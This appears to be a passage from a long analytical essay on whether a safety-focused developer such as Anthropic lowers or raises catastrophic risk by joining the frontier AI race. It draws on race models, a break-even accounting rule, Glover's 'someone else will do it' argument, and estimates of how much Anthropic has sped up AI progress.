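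Mowshowitz has found a flaw in the result. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, which he takes as proof that a company will make one submission for the law and another "for real". One innocent explanation is that any lawyer would advise against making an ambitious internal goal legally binding. But if even the most willing developer does this, the law mostly captures the minimum. His broader objection, that Anthropic's "top" is inadequate, is stronger here, because a legislature that copies an inadequate practice may leave people thinking the problem is solved.

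A lead does seem to help with legislation in one way, by alarming people. Amodei wrote in June that Anthropic and other safety advocates had focused on measures such as transparency laws because nothing more had felt possible. Then Claude Mythos Preview showed that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity. That month the president ordered a voluntary system for government scrutiny of frontier models before release, seemingly in reaction to such risks, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Anthropic also went further, urging governments in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) to require developers to engage external evaluators, three months before Amodei volunteered to embed them.

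Only a company at the frontier can give this kind of warning from its own models. If it is careful, officials may hear about a new danger while most people still can't use the model. But the attack on Hugging Face, which came from a failure at OpenAI, also alarmed officials. A careful leader might warn them earlier and with less damage, though it has to build the dangerous model to do so.

### What else rivals copy

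Products and a faster pace of development spread between companies through the same channels as safety practices. Engineers read each other's papers and change employers, and customers ask why one company lacks what another sells. In late 2024, OpenAI introduced a reasoning model that solved problems better by first writing out intermediate steps. Other developers widely adopted the technique without a pledge or summit to persuade them, because it made their models better at mathematics and programming. Chatbots had spread in a similar way two years earlier, after the release of ChatGPT.

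A careless developer can also make its rivals less careful. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it allowed itself to release a riskier model if a rival had already released a similar one, according to TechRider.ro. Under such a rule, a competitor's example can lower OpenAI's standards as well as raise them. A full count of Anthropic's influence would therefore include the releases its models prompted as well as the practices other companies adopted from it. Amodei gives no estimate of either.

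Reasoning models also show that a practice can spread for commercial reasons and happen to help safety. The steps these models wrote out gave researchers clues about what a model was doing, which one researcher called a "happy coincidence". The three researchers whom OpenAI fired said they had warned the company about possible new designs that could make models more capable but harder to understand or control. OpenAI's research leaders agreed with them that the whole industry would have to commit to keeping frontier models monitorable.

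In Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's terms, a company that cooperates alone here could lose a lot, and one that exploits the others' restraint could gain a lot. If the new designs work, a careful company that refuses to use them may fall behind, and its refusal won't keep anyone else's models readable. If it adopts them to stay in front, its example will weaken the restraint it wanted to encourage. Evaluators could help by confirming that each company is keeping to an agreement, but they would have to know what the new designs are, and model architecture is one of the few things Anthropic won't show METR.

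## Does joining the race keep less careful developers from winning it?

A developer that can't make its rivals more careful may still keep them from winning if it is ahead when the lead matters. Anthropic reasoned this way in June 2026 about AI systems that build their own successors. According to a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint, the company thought slowing such work would be good, but could leave everyone less safe if it let "the least cautious actors" catch up.

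### What pre-emption needs

Joining the race pre-empts less careful developers only if reaching some point first gives a developer lasting power over what happens next. If a careful developer is ahead in March and a careless one passes it in May, its lead pre-empted nothing unless something irreversible happened in between.

The development most often expected to end the race is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with no human involvement. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei believes that today's models can't do this but that models may be able to in the near future. Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit, told a Bloomberg columnist that people think it would end the race because the leap in ability would be so large that the first model to make it "might be the last". Masad himself doubts this and expects bottlenecks that take years to clear. If he is right,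 the race may never end, and a careful company would have to retake the lead every few months.

The careful developer must also be less likely to cause a catastrophe than whoever would otherwise win. How much less likely depends on what makes the technology dangerous. If the main danger is sloppy security or reckless customers, a careful company could be much safer, but if nobody knows how to control a self-improving system, it might fail almost as often as a careless one. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long critique of the company, grants that Anthropic's strategy might be the best available if the risk of misalignment is negligible.

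People disagree about how much more careful Anthropic is than other developers. CA23 considers its models obviously better behaved than OpenAI's in ordinary ways. The columnist in Mint doubts that Anthropic has many more safety staff than its rivals and criticizes it for refusing a British government agency access to its latest model. These judgments are about how the company behaves now, and nobody has measured how much any difference in care would matter at the end of the race.

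Finally, the careful developer needs a fair chance of getting there first. A company in fifth place pre-empts nobody, however careful it is.

### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

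A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the other teams. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, and one team trims its safety by a tiny amount. Its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it now runs a slightly higher risk. The teams stop trimming when the gain and the loss are equal, which happens at

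*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at total safety if that is more than 1. More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins, but its safety depends on its lead, Δ, over the second team. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to Δ below the leader's. It prefers not to once the leader's safety is down to Δ/*e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams, so Δ/*e* is the highest safety level the leader can keep and still win. With a lead of 0.1 and a bitter rival (*e* = 1), that level is only 0.1.

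The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas when *μ* is 1.

| Teams | Enmity 1, capabilities unknown | Enmity 1, capabilities public | Enmity 0.5, capabilities unknown | Enmity 0.5, capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 42% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 33% | 53% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 60% | 67% |

Joining the race is dangerous in this model, since a third team raises the chance of disaster in every column. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that merging teams is the most useful way to reduce their number, which is roughly what OpenAI promised to do in its Charter. They also found, to their surprise, that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. In 2013 they thought real developers were close to that state, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build. Developers now publish their test scores with every release, so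 the public columns fit them better.

A defender of racing can fairly object that all the teams in this model are equally careful, but the same rules can be applied to a more careful leader. Suppose a company cares only about avoiding a disaster and has a lead of 0.1 over a single bitter rival. It begins with total safety. The rival cuts its own safety to just under 0.9 and moves ahead. The careful company can retake first place by trimming its safety to a little below 1, and it has good reason to, because its AI would still be much safer than the rival's. The two keep cutting in turn, and at every step the careful company is right that it would be the safer winner. They stop when the careful company's safety has fallen to 0.1, which leaves a 90 percent chance of disaster. If it had not responded to the first cut, the rival would have won with about a 10 percent chance of disaster.

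With a second bitter rival, refusing to compete would no longer keep safety from falling, because the two rivals would drive each other's safety down whatever the careful company did. This case is more realistic, since several developers are close to the frontier today. Refusing to compete may therefore achieve little by itself, but competing for good reasons doesn't stop the decline either.

The model is much simpler than a real race. In the model, the race has one finish line, only the winner can do harm, precautions always slow a team down, and nobody can make a binding agreement. Powerful AI is also equally dangerous in the model whether it arrives this year or in ten years, so the model leaves out the main drawback of joining a race, which is that everyone has less time to prepare.

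### A rival that falls behind

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a bigger lead always makes the winner safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that a bigger lead can also make the race more dangerous.

In the model, two states compete for a military or political advantage. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge about the technology and learns by chance as time passes. In every period, a state can use the technology or wait to understand it better. A more powerful version makes a state more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state at the third level has mastered the technology and can use it safely.

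A state that is behind may never reach the third level before its rival wins, so waiting is worth less to it. Whether it gambles depends on its enmity multiplied by the chance that its inferior version decides the race. When that product is very small, both states wait for mastery and nothing goes wrong. For middling values, the laggard waits until it catches up, so a close race is the more dangerous one. When the product is large, the laggard gambles at once, and the danger falls if it draws level. (The exact thresholds hold only under certain conditions on the other risks, though the authors' calculations give a similar pattern more widely.)

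In this model the second team can cause the disaster itself, whereas in the earlier one it only loses. A careful company that pulls ahead of a hostile and capable rival may therefore provoke the recklessness it hoped to pre-empt. The leader may become more reckless too. Stafford and colleagues found that it sometimes uses a riskier version to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. The leader's reasoning for pre-empting the laggard can be correct, but acting on it still adds to the risk.

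Safer technology can also backfire. In one of their low-enmity examples, both states always use their most powerful version if the risk of disaster on each attempt is below about 17 percent, but just above that threshold the laggard holds back. Cutting the risk from 18 to 16 percent would then make a disaster more likely overall, because the laggard would stop being cautious. This complicates the case for sharing safety techniques with rivals, though the problem is smaller when enmity is high, since bitter rivals would use the dangerous version anyway.

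### An accounting rule

Neither model includes the harm from bringing powerful AI forward. A simple rule does. Joining the race lowers the risk of catastrophe if

(added chance of winning) × (difference in catastrophe risk) > (years of acceleration) × (risk added per year lost)

The left side is the gain from pre-emption, and the right side is the world's loss from having less time to work on safety, pass laws and build defences.

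Suppose joining the race gives a careful developer a 25 percent chance of winning, and a catastrophe is 5 percentage points less likely if it wins than if a rival does. Before counting any acceleration, joining then lowers the risk of catastrophe by 25% × 5 = 1.25 points. If each year by which powerful AI arrives sooner adds 2 points of risk, joining lowers the overall risk only if it brings powerful AI forward by less than 1.25 / 2 = 0.625 years, or 7.5 months. These numbers are invented, and it is hard to estimate how much one developer accelerates the field.

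Only wins taken from less careful developers should count toward the added chance of winning. If 10 of those 25 percentage points come from another company that is just as careful, the gain falls to 15% × 5 = 0.75 points and the break-even falls to 4.5 months. For this reason, every careful developer after the first has a weaker case for joining.

The rule so far assumes that rivals behave the same whether or not the careful developer joins. But they may copy its precautions, or cut corners to keep up with it. Let *p* be its chance of winning, *d* the difference in risk, *i* the points that its influence takes off its rivals' risk, and *k* the points that extra corner-cutting adds. The gain becomes

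*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × (*i* − *k*)

The table starts from a rival whose victory carries a 10 percent risk and a careful developer whose victory carries 5 percent.

| What happens when the careful developer joins | Gain in points | Break-even acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals don't change | 1.25 | 7.5 months |
| Its influence cuts rivals' risk by 1 point | 2.0 | 12 months |
| Rivals cut corners, which adds 2 points | −0.25 | None |
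| Both of these | 0.5 | 3 months |
| Only the careful developer cuts corners, which adds 2 points to its own risk | 0.75 | 4.5 months |

In the third row, joining does harm even if it doesn't speed anything up. The careful developer loses the race three times out of four in this example, so a one-point change in its rivals' conduct matters three times as much as a one-point change in its own. A developer that expects to win less than half the time should therefore worry more about how its presence affects its rivals' conduct than about its own conduct if it won.

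### "Someone else will build it anyway"

People often reduce the case for joining the race to the claim that someone else will build powerful AI anyway. This argument is much older than AI. In a 1975 paper (also published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*; Glover, 2003), the philosopher Jonathan Glover considered a scientist who takes a job improving chemical weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else will take the job if he refuses. Glover was uneasy with the argument because it excuses almost anything, including working as a hired killer, since someone else is always willing to do it.

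Glover still took the scientist's argument seriously, because he thought an act's consequences make it right or wrong. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on the paper, summarizes his position that an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong, but that acts that seem to make no difference often do make one. He looked for the consequences the scientist had left out.

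It matters what else the scientist could have done. The other applicants probably don't choose their work for its social value, so little is lost elsewhere if one of them takes the weapons job. A conscientious scientist who turns it down can do something more useful. Similarly, people who join a careful AI company might otherwise have worked on safety somewhere that doesn't build frontier models, though with worse access to them.

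A scientist's decision about whether to take the job also affects colleagues. If a respected scientist accepts, the work becomes more respectable, and if he refuses on principle, others may think again. An applicant who merely failed to get the job would have no such effect. In a passage Stafforini quotes, Glover wrote that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". He conceded that this depends on who refuses, since a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter enormously, while one by an obscure scientist with a family to feed might achieve nothing. Anthropic was closer to the obscure scientist when it held back its first model in 2022, but it is famous now, and a public refusal would be harder to ignore.

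These effects can also reinforce themselves, which Glover called a spiral. When some people sell a currency, others lose confidence and sell too. Similarly, a developer that joins the race makes it look more winnable and more urgent to the next one, and a serious competitor leaving might do the opposite. Glover warned that nobody can say in advance where a spiral starts or how fast it will go, so we can't predict one here, but the possibility is a reason to be cautious about saying that one developer's choice "makes no difference."

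Glover also disputed the idea that a harm too small to notice counts as zero. Suppose a hundred bandits each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' plates. No villager can notice the loss of any one bean, but they all miss lunch. Glover held that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. The whole AI industry brings powerful AI forward by years, and by the same reasoning, a developer that contributes only three weeks can't treat those weeks as nothing.

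Glover's arguments don't all support critics of racing. He had little patience with the question "What if everyone did that?". He pointed out that a country guided by this question, without regard for how others will really behave, might disarm alone and be destroyed. He was also suspicious of people who refuse to take part in a wrong mainly to avoid guilt, since others may suffer as a result. This criticism would apply to a developer that left the race only to feel innocent.

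The AI industry differs from the weapons laboratory in a way that weakens the racing argument. The laboratory has one vacancy, so the scientist who takes it keeps someone else out, but the AI industry has no fixed number of places. When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, OpenAI carried on, and the world had one more frontier developer. It may well be true that someone else will build the technology anyway, but it doesn't follow that a developer who joins the race replaces anyone. To claim that it does, the developer has to show that it took first place, or the customers and researchers needed to reach it, from a less careful developer.

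### How long anybody leads

The lead among AI models changes hands quickly. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after March 2023, and no model has led for as long since. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks.

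By late November 2026 there was no clear leader. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index and trailed it by three points on another. Google claimed that Gemini 4 Neon ranked first on a third index, for coding agents, and had said in September that it was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. These comparisons leave out unreleased models, so a company may be further ahead than they show. But if the race ended at an unpredictable moment, the winner would probably be whichever company had the newest model that month.

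This makes the 25 percent in the example fairly generous. Four evenly matched companies would each have that chance, and if a careful one won, the company that would have won without it would most likely be another leader rather than the most reckless developer in the field.

Open-weight models also complicate pre-emption. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. For each day, its researchers found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. When they required the open model to score strictly higher than the leading model, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, which is about seven months of progress, since Epoch AI finds that the frontier rises by 14 points a year.

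The true lag may be longer. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't practise on, and that closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. Epoch's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months in October.

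On any of these figures, a careful company that develops an ability first can't keep it from everyone else for long. If a harm requires only that ability and not a lead over other developers, getting there first only postpones the harm. For example, an attacker doesn't need the best model to turn published security fixes into working attacks. Epoch's researchers did this for the Firefox browser with the open model GLM-5.3, before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

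A lead of a few months can still help defenders. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws in their software. In June, 21 notable organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Anthropic was not responsible for all of these disclosures, but they suggest that a short lead is more useful for helping defenders than for keeping others from the same capability.

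### A company or a state?

The strength of the pre-emption argument depends on the rival. If the rival is another American company, the careful developer has a reasonable chance of beating it, but the difference in care may be small. The leading American developers recruit from the same pool, answer to the same laws and signed the same White House Accord. If the difference is 1 point rather than 5, a 25 percent chance of winning gains only a quarter of a point, and the break-even falls to six or seven weeks.

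If the rival is an authoritarian state, the difference in risk could be much larger, but one company's entry hardly changes the national lead. Suppose a victory by that state would add 20 percentage points of risk, and the careful company's presence makes that victory 2 percentage points less likely. The gain is 0.4 points, and the break-even is about ten weeks. Defenders of racing can overstate the case by combining the high chance of winning against the first rival with the large difference in risk from the second.

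There is also no agreement on what would count as winning the race with China. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't stop while China continues, but asks what it means to lead, including in which abilities, by how much and for how long. He doubts that having a slightly better model would lead to military domination, because manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. He also asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

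In Stafford and colleagues' model, a developer gives up if it is hopelessly behind and can wait if it is level with the leader, but a bitter rival slightly behind has the most reason to gamble. That is worrying because, if Amodei is right about how close behind Chinese developers are, a gamble could look worthwhile to them.

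## How much does a safety-focused developer speed up AI progress?

A break-even of 7.5 months is useful only when compared with an estimate of the actual acceleration. For Anthropic, the acceleration is how much later today's models would have arrived if its founders had stayed at OpenAI or left the field. Researchers can't observe what would have happened, but they can try to estimate the delay by removing Anthropic's models from the record and seeing what remains, by working out how an extra competitor changes an idealized race, or by tracing particular effects, such as a rival's hurried release, and guessing how much each one mattered.

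### Deleting Anthropic's models

Removing Anthropic's models from the record is easiest on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's lead in years is the gap between its new model's score and the best score any other developer has reached by release day, divided by the yearly rate at which the frontier was rising. Epoch AI estimates that rate at 14 points a year for reasoning models, which began in September 2024, and 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Four Anthropic models arguably set an overall record.

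| Model | Release | Points above the best rival | Pace, in points a year | The gap in weeks | Days until another developer passed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 0.3 | 6 | 3 | 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 1.2 | 6 | 10 | 84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | None | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 0.8 | 14 | 3 | At least 84 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored 130.0 when the best rival, OpenAI's GPT-4o, had 128.8. At 6 points a year, the other developers would have needed about ten weeks to close that gap. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed pace. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dated the speed-up to April 2024 and put the pace at about 8 points a year before it and 15 after. At 15 points a year, closing the gap would have taken about four weeks.

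Two of the four claims also depend on the edition of the index. In the data of 1 September 2026, Opus 4.6 scores 0.1 points below a model that OpenAI had released in December. In an earlier edition from Epoch AI, it scores 0.8 points above that model. In both editions it scores below GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI released on the same day as Opus 4.6. Fable 5 leads OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in the later edition and trails it by 0.3 points in the earlier one. Differences this small are well within the margin of error, which for Fable 5 is about 3 points either way. If Fable 5's true lead was 3 points, that lead was equivalent to eleven weeks rather than three.

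The last column of the table gives longer times because scores jump when new models are released. OpenAI's o1-mini, which ended Sonnet's lead after twelve weeks, beat it by more than 6 points. For someone who cares when a particular ability first exists, the wait for another developer's better model is the better measure. That wait was twelve weeks for Sonnet and is at least as long for Fable 5, which no other developer had passed by 1 September. But a small difference in score can change this measure a lot. No other developer passed OpenAI's o3 for 216 days in 2025, though xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of it after 84 days.

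Anthropic held the record for about a sixth of the time between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and September 2026. Removing its models doesn't change the frontier for the rest of that period. The delays from removing them don't accumulate either, because each time a rival passed Anthropic, the frontier was back where it would have been without the company, unless the rival had hurried because of Anthropic. So a careful developer that always stayed slightly behind the leaders would not directly speed up progress on this measure.

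The same calculation for OpenAI gives a larger effect. OpenAI set ten of the thirteen records among reasoning models, and Anthropic set one. Without OpenAI's models, the first to reach o1-mini's level is R1, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in January 2025, 130 days after o1-mini. That probably underestimates the delay, possibly by a lot, because o1 had already shown other developers that reasoning models worked.

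As that example shows, the method's main fault is that it removes one company and assumes everyone else would have behaved the same. If Claude's releases made rivals hurry, the method understates how much Anthropic sped up progress. If Anthropic's researchers would otherwise have helped OpenAI build better models, the method overstates the acceleration, and Anthropic may even have slowed progress. Amodei had helped build OpenAI's early language models, and OpenAI would very likely have gained something from keeping him and his colleagues.

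The record also leaves out unreleased models. Amodei says Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026, and Fable 5, presumably one of them, went on sale in June. If the February version was already as good as Fable 5, no other developer released its equal for more than six months, which is close to the break-even. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored within a point of Fable 5, on 23 April, so Anthropic's private lead over OpenAI was probably two or three months at most, and shorter if OpenAI had also held its model back.

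### A race with one more competitor

Economists have a standard model for estimating the effect of an extra competitor, which they developed to study companies racing to patent an invention. Glenn Loury published the best-known version in 1979, and Tom Lee and Louis Wilde revised it in 1980. In the model, each company has a constant rate of success, and the race ends when one succeeds.

Suppose four developers are trying to build powerful AI, and each has a success rate of 0.1 a year, so any one of them alone would take ten years on average. Their rates add up to 0.4, so the average wait for the first success is 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 years. A fifth developer with the same rate raises the total to 0.5 and cuts the average wait to 2 years. In general, adding one developer to *n* equally capable ones shortens the average wait by a fraction 1 / (*n* + 1), which is a fifth in this example.

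Incumbents may change their own spending when a new rival enters, and the two versions of the model predict opposite changes. In Loury's version, companies commit to all their research spending at the start. Each spends less when there are more rivals, because it is less likely to win, though the invention still arrives sooner overall. In Lee and Wilde's version, companies pay as they go and can stop when somebody wins, and each spends more when there are more rivals. AI developers have both kinds of spending. Anthropic owes a large bill for chips and servers whatever happens, as in Loury's version, but it could hire more people next month in response to a rival, as in Lee and Wilde's.

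| What happens | Total rate per year | Average wait | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four developers, no newcomer | 0.40 | 2.5 years | None |
| A fifth joins and the four don't react | 0.50 | 2.0 years | 6 months |
| A fifth joins and the four try a tenth harder | 0.54 | 1.85 years | 7.8 months |
| A fifth joins and the four ease off by a tenth | 0.46 | 2.17 years | 3.9 months |
| A fifth joins with half its chips and staff taken from the four | 0.45 | 2.2 years | 3.3 months |
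| A fifth joins with all its chips and staff taken from the four | 0.40 | 2.5 years | None |

These numbers are invented, but they show that the speedup depends heavily on where the newcomer gets its resources. A company that only hires people and rents chips that its rivals would have used doesn't speed up AI progress. One that attracts new money and also frightens its rivals into working harder speeds it up by more than the 7.5-month break-even.

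*Anthropic AI made the right call*, a short forum post defending the release of Claude 3 Opus, argues that competition mostly moves resources between developers. If OpenAI alone had the best model, investors could expect it to charge high prices and would invest accordingly. If several developers have equally good models, investors can't tell which will win, so they divide their money, and they expect lower profits from any winner. In the post's example, investors give OpenAI a third of what it would have received as a monopolist.

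This is right about profits, but competition does not seem to have discouraged investment in AI. Companies also spend because they fear what will happen if a competitor spends more. A search company that would have left chatbots alone for five years has to build one when its users start using a rival's. Chip factories take years to build, so the supply of chips is nearly fixed over a few months, and a new developer mostly gets them by outbidding someone else. Over several years, its orders help pay for new factories. The last row of the table is therefore fairly accurate for a newcomer's first year but inaccurate by its fifth.

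How much a newcomer brings powerful AI forward also depends on how far away it is. A newcomer that cuts the wait by a fifth brings it forward by six months if the wait is two and a half years, but by two years if the wait is ten. Joining early can therefore bring AI forward more than joining late, but newcomers rarely begin at full size. If the field was ten years from powerful AI in 2021, a startup that added 1 percent to the field's total effort would have brought the date forward by about five weeks. Anthropic was small then and is large now, so the model gives a modest figure for its founding and larger figures for its growth.

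The model's estimate is probably also too high because it treats each developer's efforts as independent, so that a fifth developer adds as much as the first. But frontier developers follow much the same recipe, use similar chips, and learn of each other's methods within months. If progress depends mostly on how much computing power the biggest training run can use, a fifth company with slightly smaller runs adds almost nothing, which is the result one gets from deleting Anthropic's models. However, developers do try partly different things, and a discovery at one becomes useful to all, so the true effect should be somewhere between the two methods' estimates.

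### Did Anthropic hurry ChatGPT?

The best-known case in which Anthropic may have hurried a rival happened before Anthropic had released anything. In the autumn of 2022, OpenAI planned to release GPT-4 early in 2023, along with a few chatbots for people to try. According to Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, which relied on people who knew the company's inner workings, some executives then began to worry that rivals would upstage them with their own chatbots. They also thought that releasing an older model would bring in useful feedback. So the company took an unreleased chatbot built on an improved GPT-3 and spent thirteen days getting it ready for release.

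The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that the rival was Anthropic, and that rumours of its chatbot had spread within OpenAI. If so, Anthropic helped start the race by building a chatbot, even though it had decided not to release it. A developer that stays quiet can still alarm its competitors, because people in the industry talk to each other.

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. If OpenAI had kept to its original plan, the public would have got a good chatbot up to three and a half months later than it did, though the plan might also have changed for other reasons. Willison (2025) recalls a Forbes report that OpenAI nearly didn't release ChatGPT at all because its own staff were unimpressed. People who expect little from a product can easily put it off, so fear of a rival may have been why OpenAI released ChatGPT when it did.

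But releasing a chatbot three months earlier doesn't bring powerful AI forward by three months. Google, Microsoft and many investors changed their plans when they saw how many people used ChatGPT, and they would have done the same the following spring if it had come out then. Meanwhile, researchers and chipmakers were already working on the next models. How much sooner powerful AI arrives because of the earlier release depends on how much the excitement sped up progress, and hardly anyone has tried to estimate that.

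### Published guesses

Paul Christiano is one of the few people to have published a numerical estimate of this effect, in his case for his own work. From 2017 to 2020 he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI, where Amodei was at first his manager. In RLHF, people rate what a model produces, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of output they rated highly. Christiano meant it as a first step toward solving harder safety problems, but it also helped make chatbots pleasant enough to sell.

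In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano "wildly" guesses that his involvement in RLHF and early language models made him one of the hundred people who did most to speed up AI, but not one of the top ten. He estimates that he sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent over the years he was involved, which he thinks brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days.

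He gave several reasons for his estimate, and they are more useful than the number. He thought others would soon have developed RLHF, because it became more valuable as models improved, and that training a model on examples of good conversations worked nearly as well. He also argued that safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, so their accidental contribution should be presumed small unless the details of a case show otherwise. He added that faster progress early on might slow progress later, by the overhang argument that Altman made for an early AGI, and that this would cancel most of the benefit of holding RLHF back.

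One critic disagreed sharply in the comments on Christiano's post. He thought ChatGPT's success had come mostly from RLHF, and he put the effect of that success at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He also doubted that RLHF had been bound to appear soon, since no other developer focused on capabilities had built the necessary systems in the year and a half after GPT-3, except Anthropic, where many of the staff were the same people.

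The critic guessed that the world would invest $200 billion to $500 billion in AI in 2023, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano replied that such an increase might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. The critic thought the $10 billion would do three to five times as much per dollar as other AI investment, because more of it would go directly toward AGI. Applying that multiplier to Christiano's one or two weeks gives roughly three to ten weeks. Christiano also estimated that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

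Two people who disagreed about almost everything in the case both estimated that ChatGPT, the most successful consumer product in the field, sped up AI progress by weeks rather than months or years. Anthropic is responsible for part of that effect only to the extent that fear of Anthropic hurried the release, and hurrying a release has a smaller effect than causing it. A reasonable guess for Anthropic's share is a few days, perhaps a week.

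Christiano's conversion from money to time is also a rough check on the patent race model. If 2 to 5 percent more investment saves one or two weeks, a company that raised the field's total investment by a quarter would proportionally save ten to twelve weeks. The patent race model gives six months for the same increase. Most of the difference comes from diminishing returns, which Christiano accounts for and the simple model omits. A second billion dollars buys less progress than the first when people are waiting for the same experiments to finish.

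Others have weighed Anthropic's acceleration without putting a figure on it. Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), lists faster timelines and a more intense race among the harms a frontier developer does by default. He still thinks Anthropic is good for the world on balance, because it can do useful things that only frontier developers can. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be. He was about to join Anthropic and had shown the post to both his old and new employers before publishing it, but he wrote that he spoke only for himself.

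Jaan Tallinn, who invested in Anthropic's first funding round, has answered a narrower criticism about his own role. He thinks the founders could easily have raised the same money from ordinary venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms. That seems likely, given how much investors paid for stakes in other companies with founders from OpenAI. But it only reduces his share of responsibility for the acceleration, because Anthropic would have had the same effect on the pace of AI if someone else had funded it.

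Some of Anthropic's critics believe that founding a second frontier company shortened the time to powerful AI so much that none of Anthropic's later work could make up for it. They don't say how many months were lost or how much safety progress would have been enough. Some of its defenders think that people worry far too much about small accelerations, and that it is worse to leave frontier work to researchers who don't care about the risks. The two sides disagree partly about how much harm losing a month does, so estimating the number of months would not fully settle the dispute.

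Nearly all the people named here had a stake in the answer. Christiano was defending his own research, Carlsmith was taking a job, and Tallinn had invested. People with enough inside knowledge to make an estimate mostly got it by taking part, but their stakes are still a good reason to treat the smallest figures with some suspicion.

### Counting the same weeks twice

Tracing the effect of each cause separately and adding them up can greatly overstate the total. ChatGPT needed a type of neural network that Google researchers had invented, money from Microsoft, years of work on GPT-3, RLHF, and executives who were nervous about a rival. If any one of these had been missing, it might have come out later or not at all. If its release brought AI forward by four weeks, crediting all four weeks to each of the five causes gives a total of twenty weeks, five times their combined effect.

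Christiano raised a version of this objection to the $10 billion estimate, because similar effects could be attributed to Google's leadership decisions, GPT-3's release and many other things. Still, if a developer's presence was necessary for a four-week acceleration, all four weeks count toward its own effect, even if other causes were also necessary. Adding up such figures for different causes as if they were separate would be a mistake.

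It is also possible to overestimate the speedup, because effects that speed AI up tend to produce products and investments that people write about, while effects that slow it down leave much less evidence. Newspapers would rarely report that Anthropic had hired a researcher away from a faster-moving competitor, or that a rival had delayed a training run to copy one of Anthropic's safety tests. Published safety methods can slow AI progress, but they can also speed it up, since better-behaved models sell better and the sales help pay for the next model.

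### When AI helps to build AI

Anthropic can now speed up the field in a way that hardly existed when Christiano wrote, by selling AI that writes software, which is most of what AI researchers produce. Claude also writes most of the code that Anthropic merges into its own systems. If AI tools speed up AI research, a developer's products could matter more than its place on an index.

So far the effect on overall speed seems smaller than the amount of code suggests. Anthropic looked for a sustained doubling of its pace of progress and didn't find one. This is plausible even if Claude is very good at programming, because coding is only part of the work. The rest includes deciding what to try and waiting for experiments on a limited number of chips. Suppose coding takes 40 percent of the time needed to build a new model and Claude does it five times faster. Coding then takes 8 percent of the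 original time and the other work still takes 60, so the company works about one and a half times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the company would work only 1.7 times as fast.

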